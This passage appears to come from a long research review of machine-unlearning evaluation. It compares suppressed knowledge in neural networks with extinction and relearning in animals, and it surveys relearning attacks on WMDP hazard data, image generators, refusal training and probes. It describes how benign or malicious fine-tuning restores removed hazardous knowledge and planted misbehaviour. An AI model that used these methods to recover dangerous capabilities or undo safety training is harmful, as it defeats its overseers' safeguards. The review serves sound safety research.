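The invented birthdays gave a different result. An untreated model that had never seen them reached at most 31.2% on the held-out birthdays after retraining on the others, so the facts were close to independent. A model treated with RMU recovered most of its accuracy, but the recovery rate for the other two methods was below 35%. If the original model answered nearly every question correctly, models treated with those two methods did little better than the model that had never learned the birthdays, which is the result expected if the facts had been removed. But the same retraining did recover the facts in an earlier version of the data that accidentally gave a few names two different birthdays, so a small flaw in the data was enough to reverse the conclusion.

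The test could also miss knowledge that is still there, as Deeb and Roger acknowledge. If unlearning hid each fact in a separate part of the network, retraining on some facts might not release the others. The test is also hard to apply to skills, because nobody knows how to divide an ability such as programming into parts where learning one doesn't help with the others.

### Loosely related text

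*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) tests how closely retraining text must relate to the unlearned knowledge to restore it. The researchers applied several unlearning methods to WMDP's biology and cybersecurity material, then retrained the models on general paragraphs based on public articles. The paragraphs related to 15 of the benchmark's questions but answered none of the test questions. GPT-4 rated the models' free-form answers to 70 questions on a scale of 1 to 10. The scores below are for a 7-billion-weight model that was unlearned with LoRA.

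| Unlearning method | Original | After unlearning | After retraining | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 5.92 | 1.67 | 5.20 | 0.83 |
| Gradient ascent with a retention term | 5.92 | 1.09 | 5.20 | 0.85 |
| Negative preference optimization | 5.92 | 1.00 | 5.08 | 0.83 |

These recovery fractions probably overstate how much knowledge returned. The published example of an answer after unlearning is a string of broken words, and retraining on almost any fluent text might fix that. A judge rating answer quality will score a fluent reply higher even if it contains little knowledge. Recovery also depended on the test format. Models treated with RMU easily regained the ability to answer multiple-choice questions, but Hu and colleagues could not effectively get them to complete sentences about the same material.

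Their tests with single names are less open to this objection, because a name is either in the output or not. They made a small model forget facts about TOFU's invented authors, then retrained it on text that left out one book by each author. After light unlearning, the retrained model produced the missing titles more than 70% of the time. It produced them less often after heavier unlearning or after more than about 40 steps of retraining.

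In a simpler experiment, a model memorized lists of first names in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark". Unlearning reduced its success at producing the pair to zero. Hu and colleagues then retrained it on different texts, none of which contained the pair:

| Retraining text | Pair returned |
|---|---|
| English text ending in "Anthony" | 100% |
| English women's names | 20% |
| Japanese text ending in "Anthony" | 9% |
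| Gibberish | 9% |
| None | 0% |

The gibberish result belongs with the tests of unrelated training in the previous section. It means that some of the learned behaviour returns without any related material, so a tester should also retrain the model separately on meaningless text and subtract that effect from the effect of the related text.

### Same sentence, different subject

A 2025 benchmark called BLUR sorted retraining texts by how close their topic was to the material models had been trained to forget, and found that closer texts brought back more of it. But the sets of texts also differed in size, so some models received more training steps than others. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gave every model the same number of steps and used each model's best score during retraining, and most of the difference disappeared. Passages of "Lorem ipsum", the mock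 Latin that designers use as filler, brought back facts about Harry Potter about as well as passages about Harry Potter did.

They then compared retraining on the same topic with retraining on the same sentence structure. After the model had unlearned ten of TOFU's authors, they gave it an author's place and date of birth and asked for the full name. One retraining set contained other questions about the same authors. The second also asked for full names, but those of different authors. In one comparison, retraining on the first set brought back no names at any point, while retraining on the second brought back 20% after 11 steps and 80% after 23, though 80% of ten authors is only about eight names. A model that had never been trained on the ten authors scored 0% throughout with either set, so the retraining had not supplied the answers.

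This contrast may exaggerate the importance of structure. The questions about the same authors usually gave the name and asked for a detail, whereas the test gave details and asked for the name. Language models often can't reverse a fact they have learned in one direction, so the questions about the same authors may have failed for that reason. A fairer comparison would also include questions about these authors that give details and ask for another kind of name, such as a book title.

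However, the pattern also appeared with knowledge from pretraining. Yoon, Hong and colleagues made a model forget how to answer trivia about Harry Potter and tested it on ten similarly worded questions. Retraining on passages about Harry Potter had little effect, although the passages fully or partly answered five of the ten. Retraining on questions and answers about other fictional worlds restored the scores, sometimes to the original level or above. In a third experiment, they copied sentences from a forgotten article about an enzyme and replaced the important words with nonsensical ones, such as "stalactites" for "metalloproteases". About 24 steps of retraining on the altered text restored almost everything, although the text still contained the enzyme's name and some of the original vocabulary.

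The researchers' explanation is that unlearning mostly suppresses the phrasing that the answers share. As unlearning continued, the loss rose more on the words common to many answers ("The full name of the author is...") than on the names. When the researchers supplied that opening, the treated model completed it with the correct name about 90% of the time. This is the study's strongest evidence that the model still retained the names, because it required no retraining.

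If repeated phrasing makes the unlearning easy to undo, varying the phrasing should help. Yoon, Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each question to be forgotten in a different form, then used the rewritten questions for unlearning. After 50 steps, retraining on name questions about other authors did not bring back the forgotten answers. When the model was given the start of the answer, the share of correct names fell to 0.3 after 25 steps of unlearning and to zero after that. Compared with unlearning on the original questions, the model forgot sooner and lost less of what it should have kept, with an average score of 0.31 rather than 0.16 on the other authors.

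The parallel with extinction in several contexts would suggest this result, but it doesn't establish removal, because the researchers retrained the model on questions in the old form, which the rewritten questions no longer resembled. A harder test would retrain the model on questions about other authors, written in the same varied forms as the questions used for unlearning.

Models trained to answer "I don't know" or to prefer a refusal stopped giving the names sooner than models treated with gradient ascent or negative preference optimization, but nearly all the names returned within a few steps of retraining on the same kind of sentence. Findings on counterconditioning in rats are similar.

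### A few pictures

Developers also try to make image generators forget objects or nudity. In *Memory Self-Regeneration*, Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025) retrained such models on a few pictures of the forgotten concept, plus variations the models made from those pictures. The retraining took about 15 minutes. Their recovery score uses the same formula as the recovery fraction. The table gives it for four of the methods they tested.

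| Unlearning method | Nudity | Parachute | Church | Garbage truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 60% | 81% | 72% | 49% |
| SalUn | 8% | 85% | 62% | 51% |
| AdvUnlearn | 18% | 4% | 18% | 8% |
| SH | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |

Polowczyk and colleagues distinguish short-term forgetting, which retraining on a few pictures reverses, from long-term forgetting, which persists. The SalUn row shows that how long forgetting lasts can depend on the concept as much as on the method. SH's low scores are poor evidence of removal because the method had badly damaged the model. After the model unlearned nudity, a standard measure of the difference between generated and real images, where lower is better, had risen from 17 to 129. Similarly, in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), language models whose general behaviour had collapsed recovered little. AdvUnlearn is more interesting because its images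 stayed close to normal quality (19). But it changes the part of the system that reads the prompt, while the retraining adjusts the part that makes the image, so it may have resisted this retraining without removing the concept.

The high scores are also hard to interpret because the retraining pictures showed the concept being tested. Polowczyk and colleagues retrained with LoRA, which became popular as an efficient way to teach image generators new concepts. A model that had never seen a parachute might also learn to draw one from a few pictures, and this study, unlike *UNO*, did not include such a model for comparison.

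Polowczyk and colleagues came closer to a held-out test. They took a model treated with ESD, retrained it only on nude pictures of men, and then generated 100 images of women. A detector's count for one feature specific to women rose from 39 to 158, the same as the original model's count. The pictures of men can't have taught the model that feature directly. But nudity in men and nudity in women are related, so a comparison model that knew what clothed women look like might have partly generalized from the pictures of men.

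Fine-tuning can also bring back a forgotten concept in response to prompts that don't ask for it. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) describes image generators that unlearned cars, were fine-tuned further, and then sometimes drew a car when the prompt asked for an aeroplane. This happened with four of the seven unlearning methods tested. With ESD, the return of forgotten concepts also became much stronger as more concepts were unlearned together.

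### A shared block or separate repairs

If held-out facts return and are independent of the retrained ones, the model can't have relearned them from the retraining data. Either the retraining removed a block shared by all the facts, or it repaired weights that the held-out facts share with the retrained ones, as in the network with three weights. If it removed a shared block, all the held-out facts should return together, however little they have in common with the retrained ones. The return should be only partial if the retraining repaired shared weights, and larger for facts that overlap more with the retrained ones.

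The MMLU results support the idea of a shared block. Deeb and Roger retrained the model on some subjects and tested it on another, and questions about chemistry and business have little in common besides their format. The names that returned when the researchers supplied the start of the answer also fit this explanation, since the block seems to have prevented the model from starting the answer.

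Deeb and Roger tried to create a case without a general block. They taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to unlearn some of them. They also trained it to keep other birthdays of the same kind, so that it would have to distinguish between individual people. Accuracy fell to 35% on the birthdays to be forgotten and stayed at 82% on the others. Retraining on some of the forgotten birthdays quickly restored accuracy on the other forgotten birthdays to 83%. A block can therefore apply to a list of particular people and still be removed all at once, perhaps because each name triggers the same mechanism. But the unlearning could change only the later layers, which may have made it unusually easy to undo.

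The experiment with first names is harder to explain by a single block. After 17 steps of retraining, "Anthony Mark" returned 100% of the time if the pair had appeared seven times in the original data, 97% if five times and 23% if three times. It never returned if it had appeared only once, although the model had memorized the data exactly. Lifting a single block should have brought the pair back in that case too, unless unlearning had erased weaker memories and only blocked stronger ones.

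Measuring each held-out fact separately would help to show whether retraining removes a shared block or repairs facts separately. A tester could retrain copies of the treated model on one, ten or a hundred facts, and record which held-out facts return and in what order. If retraining on one or two facts restores nearly all the others, a shared block is the more likely explanation. If the number of restored facts grows steadily with more retraining, and those most similar to the retrained facts return first, separate repairs are more likely. The difference matters for safety because someone could remove a shared block by retraining on harmless facts, and so recover the dangerous ones without knowing any of them.

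## Testing how fast the target is relearned

The behavioural test that gives the treated model the most help is to retrain it on the target itself. Almost any model will learn the target eventually, so the evidence is how quickly it does. Psychologists call the head start from earlier learning "savings", and they were measuring it before Pavlov studied extinction.

### Savings in people and other animals

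The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus introduced the measure in 1885, testing only himself. He learned lists of meaningless syllables until he could recite them, waited, and then learned the same lists again. After a day, relearning a list took about 34% less time than learning it had, so his savings were about 34%. After a month, they were still about a fifth. The measure can reveal a memory even when a person can neither recall nor recognise the material.

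The same effect occurs with languages. *Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes Korean-born adoptees raised in Sweden or the Netherlands who have no conscious memory of their first language but relearn its sound contrasts unusually fast. The researchers imitated this history in speech-recognition networks by training each network on one language and then switching it abruptly to another. In one case, accuracy on the first language fell to 25.9%, close to the 25.4% expected from shuffled audio. On retraining, the networks relearned the first language 14% faster than networks that had never been trained on it. They also did better than networks first trained on a related language, so the advantage did not come only from earlier exposure to similar sounds.

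Relearning after extinction is also often fast. In 1992, Napier, Macrae and Kehoe studied rabbits that had learned to close their third eyelid at a cue. After extinction, the rabbits relearned the response faster than they had first learned it.

But relearning can also be slow. Sean Ricker and Mark Bouton reported in 1996 that rats were slow to relearn to expect food after a cue if they had first received few pairings of the cue with food and then many extinction trials. Earlier experiments on fear had produced the same result. In some experiments of this kind, rats relearn even more slowly than untrained rats learn.

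Bouton explains both results by context. After many pairings, a rat has learned that one pairing tends to follow another, so the first new pairings put it back in the old context, much as returning it to the original chamber does. After only a few pairings, it has had little chance to learn this, so it keeps behaving as it learned to during extinction. In 2004, Bouton and colleagues found that scattering occasional pairings through extinction slowed later relearning. Those pairings should have protected the original association, so the slower relearning is unlikely to be due to greater erasure.

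Slow relearning does not show that extinction erased anything. If extinction had erased everything, the rat should relearn as fast as an untrained rat learns. A rat that relearns more slowly than that must have kept what it learned during extinction.

A memory can remain even when relearning is exactly as fast as in an untrained animal, as the earlier Rescorla–Wagner example shows. Extinction in a new chamber left the tone at 0.42 and the chamber at −0.41, for a total of 0.01. One new pairing in that chamber raises each by 0.30, bringing the total to 0.60. An untrained rat in a new chamber also goes from 0 to 0.60, so there are no savings, although half of the tone's original strength remains. In a third chamber, the first pairing would raise the trained rat's total from 0.42 to 0.77.

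By analogy, a tester should retrain a model both in the format that safety fine-tuning used and in a different one, such as plain documents instead of chat. Retraining in the different format may reveal savings that do not appear in the familiar one.

### A savings score for networks

Ebbinghaus compared relearning with his own first learning. This is a poor baseline for knowledge from pretraining, because a network starts pretraining with random weights and has to learn grammar and everything else at the same time. A mature network would learn most new facts faster than that, even if it had never met them. The comparison model is a better baseline, because it has the same general abilities as the treated model:

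savings = 1 − (steps the treated model needs / steps the comparison model needs)

Suppose the comparison model takes 400 training steps to reach a chosen score. If the treated model takes 40, its savings are 1 − 40/400 = 0.90, which is strong evidence of suppression. If it takes 350, its savings are 1 − 350/400 = 0.125, which could reflect a small remnant of the behaviour or chance, since two runs that differ only in the order of the data might easily differ by 50 steps. If fine-tuning removed the behaviour, savings should be 0. Negative savings mean the treated model learns more slowly than the comparison model.

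The final score after relearning is much less informative than the speed of relearning. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) tested classifiers trained from scratch without one of the classes. Their accuracy on the missing class was 0%, but after a relearning attack it averaged 70% across ten choices of class, compared with 85% for the original model. That is a recovery fraction of about 0.82, even though these classifiers had never learned the class.

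### Settings that change the score

The retraining data should be hard enough that the comparison model needs many steps. If that model needs only four, a difference of one step changes the savings by 0.25. The test questions should also use different wording from the retraining data, or the score may reflect how fast each model memorises specific sentences.

The learning rate that works best for one model may be too low for the other, or high enough to damage it, so a tester can try a range of rates on both models and compare the best result for each. This is also closer to what a determined attacker would do.

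It also matters which weights the retraining can change. Consider a network with only two weights, which multiplies its input by an early weight and then by a late weight. In the treated model, the early weight is 2 and unlearning has set the late weight to 0. In the comparison model, the early weight is 0.1 and the late weight is 0. Both models output 0 for every input. The tester now trains both to output 1 for an input of 1 and counts the steps until the output reaches 0.9. (The loss is half the squared error and the learning rate is 0.1.)

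| Weights trained | Steps, treated model | Steps, comparison model | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 5 | 42 | 0.88 |
| Late weight only | 5 | 2,302 | 0.998 |
| Early weight only | Never learns | Never learns | Undefined |

The treated model still has a working early weight and only has to reconnect it, so training the late weight is enough. The comparison model has to build up the early weight too, so freezing that weight makes its task far harder. Updating only some of the weights can therefore exaggerate savings, or make both models look unable to learn. The effect is less extreme in large networks, but LoRA and similar methods also restrict what training can change, so a result from LoRA alone is worth checking with full fine-tuning.

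The last choice is the threshold score that counts as success. A low threshold measures how quickly the first signs of the target appear, while a high one measures how quickly the model masters it, and the two can give different results. The tester should fix the threshold before seeing the results, and preferably report the whole learning curve.

*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) illustrates why the curve matters. Zhou taught a model with 1.5 billion weights invented facts, such as that the element of Myrorak is zoridium. For the control facts, the model saw "Myrorak" and "zoridium" equally often but never together. In another condition, it learned a wrong element for Myrorak. Zhou then trained the model on about 3,000 other facts, which made it forget much of what it had learned, although nobody had tried to make it unlearn anything.

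In all three repetitions of the experiment, the model relearned the true facts faster than it learned the control facts. It had no such advantage on facts for which it had learned a wrong answer, so practice with the question alone does not seem to produce savings. The advantage on true facts was largest after about two retraining steps and had almost disappeared by the sixteenth, so a tester who looked only at step 16 would have concluded that the model had kept nothing.

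The whole effect was about 0.69 of a training step, which Zhou expresses as 18% of the 3.7 to 4.0 steps that entirely new facts required. This differs slightly from the savings score, which would divide by the steps needed for the control facts. Zhou counted the steps needed to reach a threshold probability of 0.9, the highest value that at least 70% of a separate set of trial facts reached in both conditions. The main result does not depend on that threshold, because it averages the gains after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps.

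In Zhou's experiment, the forgetting was incomplete, so before retraining the model still gave the true facts somewhat higher probability than the control facts. Measuring each fact's gain from its own starting point partly corrects for this difference. The true facts' relearning advantage also remained after a statistical adjustment for it, but with so few repetitions neither check is conclusive.

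### Matching the outputs of a model that never learned the target

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) asked what would happen if unlearning looked perfect from the model's outputs. They trained their own small models from scratch, so they had a true comparison model, which they call the oracle.

In the language experiment, the target was Korean. The original model had 100 million weights and trained on about a billion tokens each of English and Korean. The oracle had the same design but trained only on the English. In the arithmetic experiment, the target was multiplication and division, and the models had 300 million weights. The original model trained on all four operations mixed with ordinary English text. The oracle's training data had extra English in place of the multiplication and division problems.

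The researchers then trained the original model to copy the oracle. For each piece of text, including Korean text and multiplication problems, they adjusted the original model's weights to make its probabilities for the next token match the oracle's. The loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities that is 0 only when they are identical. They trained a network with random weights to copy the oracle in the same way. In both cases, the divergence fell almost to 0.

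They now had three models that behaved almost identically: the oracle, a copy that started from the original model and a copy that started from random weights. They retrained each on the target for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens in the language experiment and 2 million in the arithmetic one. They tried ten learning rates, from one millionth to one thousandth, and measured performance every five steps. At each measurement, they highlighted the best result any rate had achieved so far.

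The copy that started from the original model relearned the target far faster than the other two models, at every learning rate in both experiments. The copy that started from random weights learned it about as fast as the oracle. Both copies had trained on the same outputs, so the difference must come from their starting weights.

The network with two weights shows how this is possible. Its two versions both output 0 for every input, but one learned the new task in 5 steps and the other in 42. Outputs depend on the product of the weights, while learning speed also depends on the size of each weight. Many combinations of weights therefore give the same outputs, and training on outputs does not favour the combination that a model without the target would have.

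A test that compares only outputs therefore can't establish removal, however many questions it includes. On the kind of text the researchers used for the matching, the copied model and the oracle would give nearly the same answers to every question, with nearly the same probabilities. They could still differ on very different inputs, so a test in a changed context might catch some cases. But if the tester compares only outputs, a model that still holds the target can meet a standard like Yoon, Jun and No's, which requires a treated model to be indistinguishable from a retrained one.

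A head start that shows up only in training is useful to someone who can download the model's weights or pay a company to fine-tune it, but not to someone who can only send prompts.

In the language experiment, the original model was trained on twice as much text as the oracle, so some of its head start may have come from the extra training, or from knowing a second language, rather than from Korean in particular. An original model trained on English and Japanese would be a useful extra control, like the related-language networks in the speech study. This is less of a problem in the arithmetic experiment, where the original model and the oracle trained for the same number of steps. The head start could also be quite different in size for dangerous knowledge in a commercial model, because such knowledge makes up a tiny share of the training data, whereas Korean made up half of the original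 model's, though one clear case is enough to support the argument against relying on outputs.

### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, classify unlearning by what happens on retraining. Let E₀ be the original model's score, Eᵤ its score after unlearning and Eᵣ its score after a brief period of retraining. Forgetting is reversible if

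Eᵤ ≪ Eᵣ ≈ E₀

and irreversible if

Eᵤ ≈ Eᵣ ≪ E₀

They add a condition to the second definition. Forgetting counts as irreversible in the useful sense only if performance on everything else stays near its original level, because otherwise the model has collapsed.

Their experiments with Yi-6B, a language model with 6 billion weights, show why the condition is needed. The researchers had it unlearn scientific abstracts and computer code, either in one request or in a series, as might happen if people kept asking a company to delete their data. The table gives the results for gradient ascent. Before unlearning, the model correctly predicted 78.9% of tokens in the text it was to forget and 65.5% in the text it was to keep.

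| Learning rate | Requests | Forgotten text, after unlearning | Forgotten text, after retraining | Other text, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 100 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 65.2% |
| 0.000005 | 100 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 65.0% |
| 0.00003 | 6 | 36.3% | 70.5% | 58.7% |
| 0.00003 | 100 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 1.8% |

At the two lower learning rates, unlearning looked drastic, but retraining reversed it completely. Only the harshest setting resisted retraining, and it also ruined the model's performance on other text. None of the six methods in the main results for this model produced targeted, irreversible forgetting. Negative preference optimization mostly did less damage than gradient ascent, and retraining partly reversed its effect at the harshest setting, from 37.8% to 57.0%.

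The point at which forgetting became irreversible varied with the task and the model. On a benchmark of school mathematics problems, the score of Qwen2.5-7B, a model similar in size to Yi-6B, fell from 80.1% to 0% after six gradient-ascent requests at the lowest learning rate, then recovered to 83.2% with retraining. After 100 requests at a learning rate of 0.000005, it stayed at 0% even after retraining, although forgetting in Yi-6B had been fully reversible at the same rate and number of requests.

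These definitions do not separate suppression from removal, because they compare the treated model only with its own earlier version. The classifiers retrained without one class would nearly meet the definition of reversible forgetting, since they also went from a very low score to a high one. Scores above the original, such as 80.8% against 78.9%, suggest that the retraining taught the model something as well as restoring what it had lost. Xu and colleagues try to limit this by keeping the retraining brief, but measuring how much brief retraining can teach would require a comparison model.

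### When treated models relearn more slowly

The image-generation study *UNO* includes such a comparison. It used several unlearning methods to make one small image generator forget the handwritten digit 1 and another forget male faces. It then retrained each resulting model for 50 steps on 20 forgotten images and generated 128 new images to see how often the forgotten kind appeared. For comparison, it did the same with a model trained from scratch without the forgotten images.

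The results are ratios, in which 1 means that the forgotten images returned to the same extent as in the retrained model:

| Unlearning method | Digit 1 | Male faces |
|---|---|---|
| UNO | 0.270 | 1.357 |
| UNO-S | 0.288 | 1.529 |
| Gradient surgery | 0.288 | 1.329 |
| Feature unlearning (Moon and colleagues) | 0.261 | 1.443 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | Not tested |
| Gradient ascent alternating with ordinary training | 0.315 | Not tested |

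The ratios above 1 for male faces are evidence of suppression. The researchers take the low ratios for the digit to mean that the models had really forgotten it, but the experiments on slow reacquisition suggest another explanation. If the memory of the digit had been removed, the ratio should be about 1. A ratio near 0.3 means that the treated models resisted learning the digit, perhaps because unlearning had trained them to turn the relevant images into 8s and 3s. That training could be masking an intact memory of the digit. The 0.000 for gradient ascent is even weaker evidence of forgetting, because the method had made the model's images unrecognisable.

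With 128 images per model, the ratios roughly fit an increase of 111 images of the digit in the retrained model and about 30 in most of the treated ones. For male faces, they fit an increase of 70 in the retrained model and 93 to 107 in the treated ones. Differences this large are unlikely to come only from chance in which images the models generated. But each figure comes from a single retraining run, so nobody knows how much it would vary in a repeat run with different images or a different seed.

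The study also measured recovery only after 50 steps, by which time the retrained model was already producing the digit in most of its images. Measuring every few steps would show whether a treated model learns faster at first and then falls behind.

### Refusal training and the return to pretrained behaviour

A savings score is hard to calculate for refusal training because there is no natural comparison model. Ji, Wang and colleagues at Peking University instead compared models that had received different amounts of safety training. In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), they argue that language models are elastic, meaning that further fine-tuning tends to return them towards their pretrained behaviour.

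In one study, researchers trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. They repeated the experiment with positive film reviews followed by negative ones. Models trained on more safe answers or positive reviews had better scores at first, but after a small amount of the opposite training, their scores fell faster and ended up lower than those of models trained on fewer. After the initial drop, the decline slowed. The drop was steeper in larger models and in versions of a small model that had more pretraining.

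A faster fall is not surprising by itself. In the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a high value also falls faster than a low one. But under that rule the higher value never drops below the lower one, so the worse final scores need another explanation. Ji and colleagues propose that the model behaves like two springs connected in series, one for the pretraining data and one for the safety data. The same force stretches both, and the stiffer spring moves less. In their theory, the stiffness is the amount of data:

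F ∝ |Dᵢ| · ΔKLᵢ

Here |Dᵢ| is the size of a dataset and ΔKLᵢ is the change in how far the model's predictions are from that data. If the pretraining data is 100,000 times larger than the safety data, further fine-tuning should disturb the model's fit to the safety data on the order of 100,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data.

The derivation treats the model as if it had trained on all the data together, but developers do safety fine-tuning after pretraining. It also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data. The spring comparison can mislead too, because a stored network does not revert by itself the way a stretched spring does when released.

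They also tested whether a model returns to an earlier state more easily than it moves to a later one. They saved three checkpoints during fine-tuning and trained each one on answers from another. In all 27 comparisons, the loss was lower when a later checkpoint learned from an earlier one's answers than the other way round. Some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, so it may have been lower just because the earlier checkpoints wrote more predictable answers.

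Later work has extended this account and revised part of it. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) applies it to individual training examples and argues that those furthest from what the safety-trained model would say do most to restore the pretrained behaviour. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, repeated the two-stage experiment and found a rapid return to the starting level however long the first stage had lasted. Likewise, models that had learned to misbehave stopped doing so after a few steps of harmless training.

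Huang and colleagues trace part of the fragility to narrow safety data. They compared four sets of safe answers, ranging from a single fixed template to answers in many styles. Models trained on the narrower sets lost their safe behaviour faster in the second stage of training, even when all the models started that stage with the same safety score, and even when it used ordinary harmless instructions. The result resembles the finding that extinction in several contexts reduces renewal, but the researchers explain it with a mathematical analysis of training and do not discuss animals.

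They then added a third stage that comes close to a savings experiment. They trained a model on a behaviour, then trained it the opposite way until its score was back near the pretrained level, and finally retrained it on the original behaviour. They chose checkpoints with matched scores, which largely avoids the unequal starting points that Zhou faced. Models that had spent longer on the behaviour in the first stage relearned it faster in the third. The pattern held for film reviews, for safe answers and for the broad misbehaviour that can follow from fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. In that last case, harmless training had made the models look well behaved again, but a few steps of malicious fine-tuning fully restored the misbehaviour.

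The misbehaviour experiment is the closest of these to acquisition, extinction and reacquisition in an animal, and it is good evidence that ordinary corrective training suppresses a planted habit instead of removing it. It is weaker evidence about models' tendency to comply with harmful requests, which they pick up in pretraining, because nobody can vary how long a model spent learning that tendency.

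The result for safe answers shows that refusal training can also leave savings. This may partly explain why Yong and Bach needed so few safety examples to keep a reasoning model refusing.

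## Looking for the target inside the network

Lee, Foote and colleagues' copied models gave nearly the same answers but had different weights. Anyone who has a model's weights can look for such differences by reading or altering the network's internal activity, or by comparing the weights before and after safety fine-tuning. Animal researchers also learned a great deal once they stopped relying on the extinguished response, and some of their best evidence did not involve the brain.

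### The association behind the response

In the 1990s, Robert Rescorla and Andrew Delamater tested extinguished cues by measuring their effect on a different behaviour. In a typical experiment, a rat learns that a light signals food pellets and a noise signals sugar water. Separately, it learns that pressing a lever earns pellets and pulling a chain earns sugar water. The light then makes the rat press the lever more, and the noise makes it pull the chain more. After extinction, rats no longer went to the food tray when the light came on, but the light still increased lever pressing about as much as it would have without extinction.

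The choice of action is what makes this convincing. A rat that had lost the link between light and pellets might still find the light exciting, but it would have no reason to prefer the lever to the chain. Rescorla reached the same conclusion by making one of the foods unpleasant after extinction, which selectively reduced responding that had originally depended on that food. (He first had to bring back some responding with a third food, because a response at zero can't fall.)

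Later researchers looked for the two kinds of learning in the brain. In 2008, Cyril Herry and colleagues recorded from neurons in the mouse amygdala, a region important for fear. Some neurons fired at the tone while the mice feared it and stopped after extinction, while others began to fire at it only during extinction. When a change of context brought the fear back, the first group fired at the tone again and the second group stopped.

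Anthony Lacagnina and colleagues went further in 2019 by switching such cells on and off in mice. They labelled the neurons that were active at a chosen time, then used light to control the labelled cells. In part of the hippocampus, silencing the neurons that had been active during extinction increased fear, and silencing those active during fear learning reduced spontaneous recovery. Stimulating each group had the opposite effect. The experiment showed that both groups affected behaviour, which recording alone could not have shown.

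In 2018, Ossama Khalaf and colleagues found that weakening an old fear in mice depended partly on reactivating the neurons involved in recalling it, which suggests that extinction can also change the original memory.

### Probes, restoration and weight changes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activity. It is the nearest equivalent to recording from brain cells, though this comparison is an inference. For example, researchers could train a probe to identify the correct year from the model's activity as it reads questions about some events, then test the probe on questions about other events. If the probe does better on the treated model than on the comparison model, the treated model's activity still contains information about the years. But the probe is separate from the model, whose own later layers may have no way to use that information.

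Restoration is closer to what Lacagnina and colleagues did. Researchers return a small part of the treated model to its state in the original model and check whether the target comes back. This tests whether the model can use the target as well as whether the target is present, because the model itself has to produce the answer. The risk is that the restored part supplies the answer.

The distance between the old and new weights is easy to measure but is the weakest evidence of removal. In the earlier two-weight network, setting the late weight to 0 silenced the output but left the early weight ready for reuse. Changing a thousand irrelevant weights as well would greatly increase the distance without removing any more of the behaviour. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) applied six treatments to the same small network. Their own edit changed 0.76% of the weights, RMU changed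 26.1% and the other four changed all of them, but a probe gave the same reading after every treatment.

### Readable information that the model does not use

Rupa and Andy's probe looks for signs that a model has memorized a passage. They used Pythia-70M, an open language model with 70 million weights. They took texts the model can recite, such as a standard software licence, and paired each with a paraphrase it can't. They trained the probe to separate recited texts from paraphrases, then tested it on a pair left out of training. A probe that had only learned particular words would fail this test.

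They also measured how well a probe could separate two sets of paraphrases that the model had not memorized, and subtracted that accuracy. The remaining gap averaged 0.323 over the layers of Pythia-70M. In an untrained copy with random weights it averaged 0.188, so more than half of the apparent signal came from the network's design and the texts. The two networks differed most in the deeper layers. In the last layer, the trained network's gap was 0.241 and the untrained network's was slightly below zero.

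Rupa and Andy then removed from one middle layer's activity the direction that the probe was reading. The gap in that layer fell from 0.643 to 0.161, but the model kept reciting. Even for the worst-affected passage, the typical probability of each correct token fell by only about 11%. The model therefore made little use of the information that the probe could easily read.

The same experiment shows why an unchanged probe result after unlearning is weaker evidence than it looks that the model can still produce the text. This probe detects whether a passage is familiar, and a model could recognise a passage without being able to produce it. Ren and colleagues' argument about gradient ascent implies that unlearning will preserve this kind of recognition. Showing that the model can still produce the text requires a different test, such as restoration or relearning.

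A very low probe score can also be mistaken for erasure when the network still holds the information. After one treatment designed to defeat the probe, a newly trained probe was right only 18.9% of the time on a two-way choice. Reversing all its answers would make it right 81.1% of the time.

### A secret that returned after one training step

For a relearning test, Rupa and Andy trained a tiny network (810,496 weights) to produce one secret string. They edited a small part of the network until it no longer produced the secret, then retrained it on the secret itself. After one retraining step, it produced the secret with a probability above 0.90. The probe's score on the edited network had stayed at 1.000, its maximum, throughout.

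Neither number establishes suppression, although the result looks like it. The unedited network, which had the secret memorized all along, took two steps by the same count, so a difference of a step or two means little. The comparison also lacked a network that had never learned the secret. With only one secret, the probe has a single memorized string to separate from the others, which almost guarantees a perfect score, as Rupa and Andy acknowledge. Training on similar text without the secret did not bring it back, and its probability stayed below 0.0026 over 50 steps.

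Rupa and Andy's experiment with nine secrets is more convincing because it includes a comparison model. This model was trained on the same prompts with a different random ending each time, so it had no fixed secrets to store. They trained the network that had learned the secrets to match the comparison model's outputs. Both models then gave the secrets a probability of almost zero. But the probe, tested on prompts left out of its training, scored 0.922 on the retrained network and at most 0.661 on the comparison model. Lee, Foote and colleagues found the same mismatch between outputs and internal representations through relearning.

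These results may not carry over to knowledge from pretraining. When Rupa and Andy planted a secret in Pythia-70M by fine-tuning, a probe trained on passages memorized in pretraining performed at chance on the secret in nearly every layer. Planted memories evidently look different inside the model from those acquired in pretraining.

### Correct answers in 23 unlearned models

The largest recent test on hazardous knowledge comes from Anthropic's fellowship programme. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget the cybersecurity part of WMDP. They conclude that most unlearning methods tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. 新智元's Chinese news report on the study, *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives the detailed figures.

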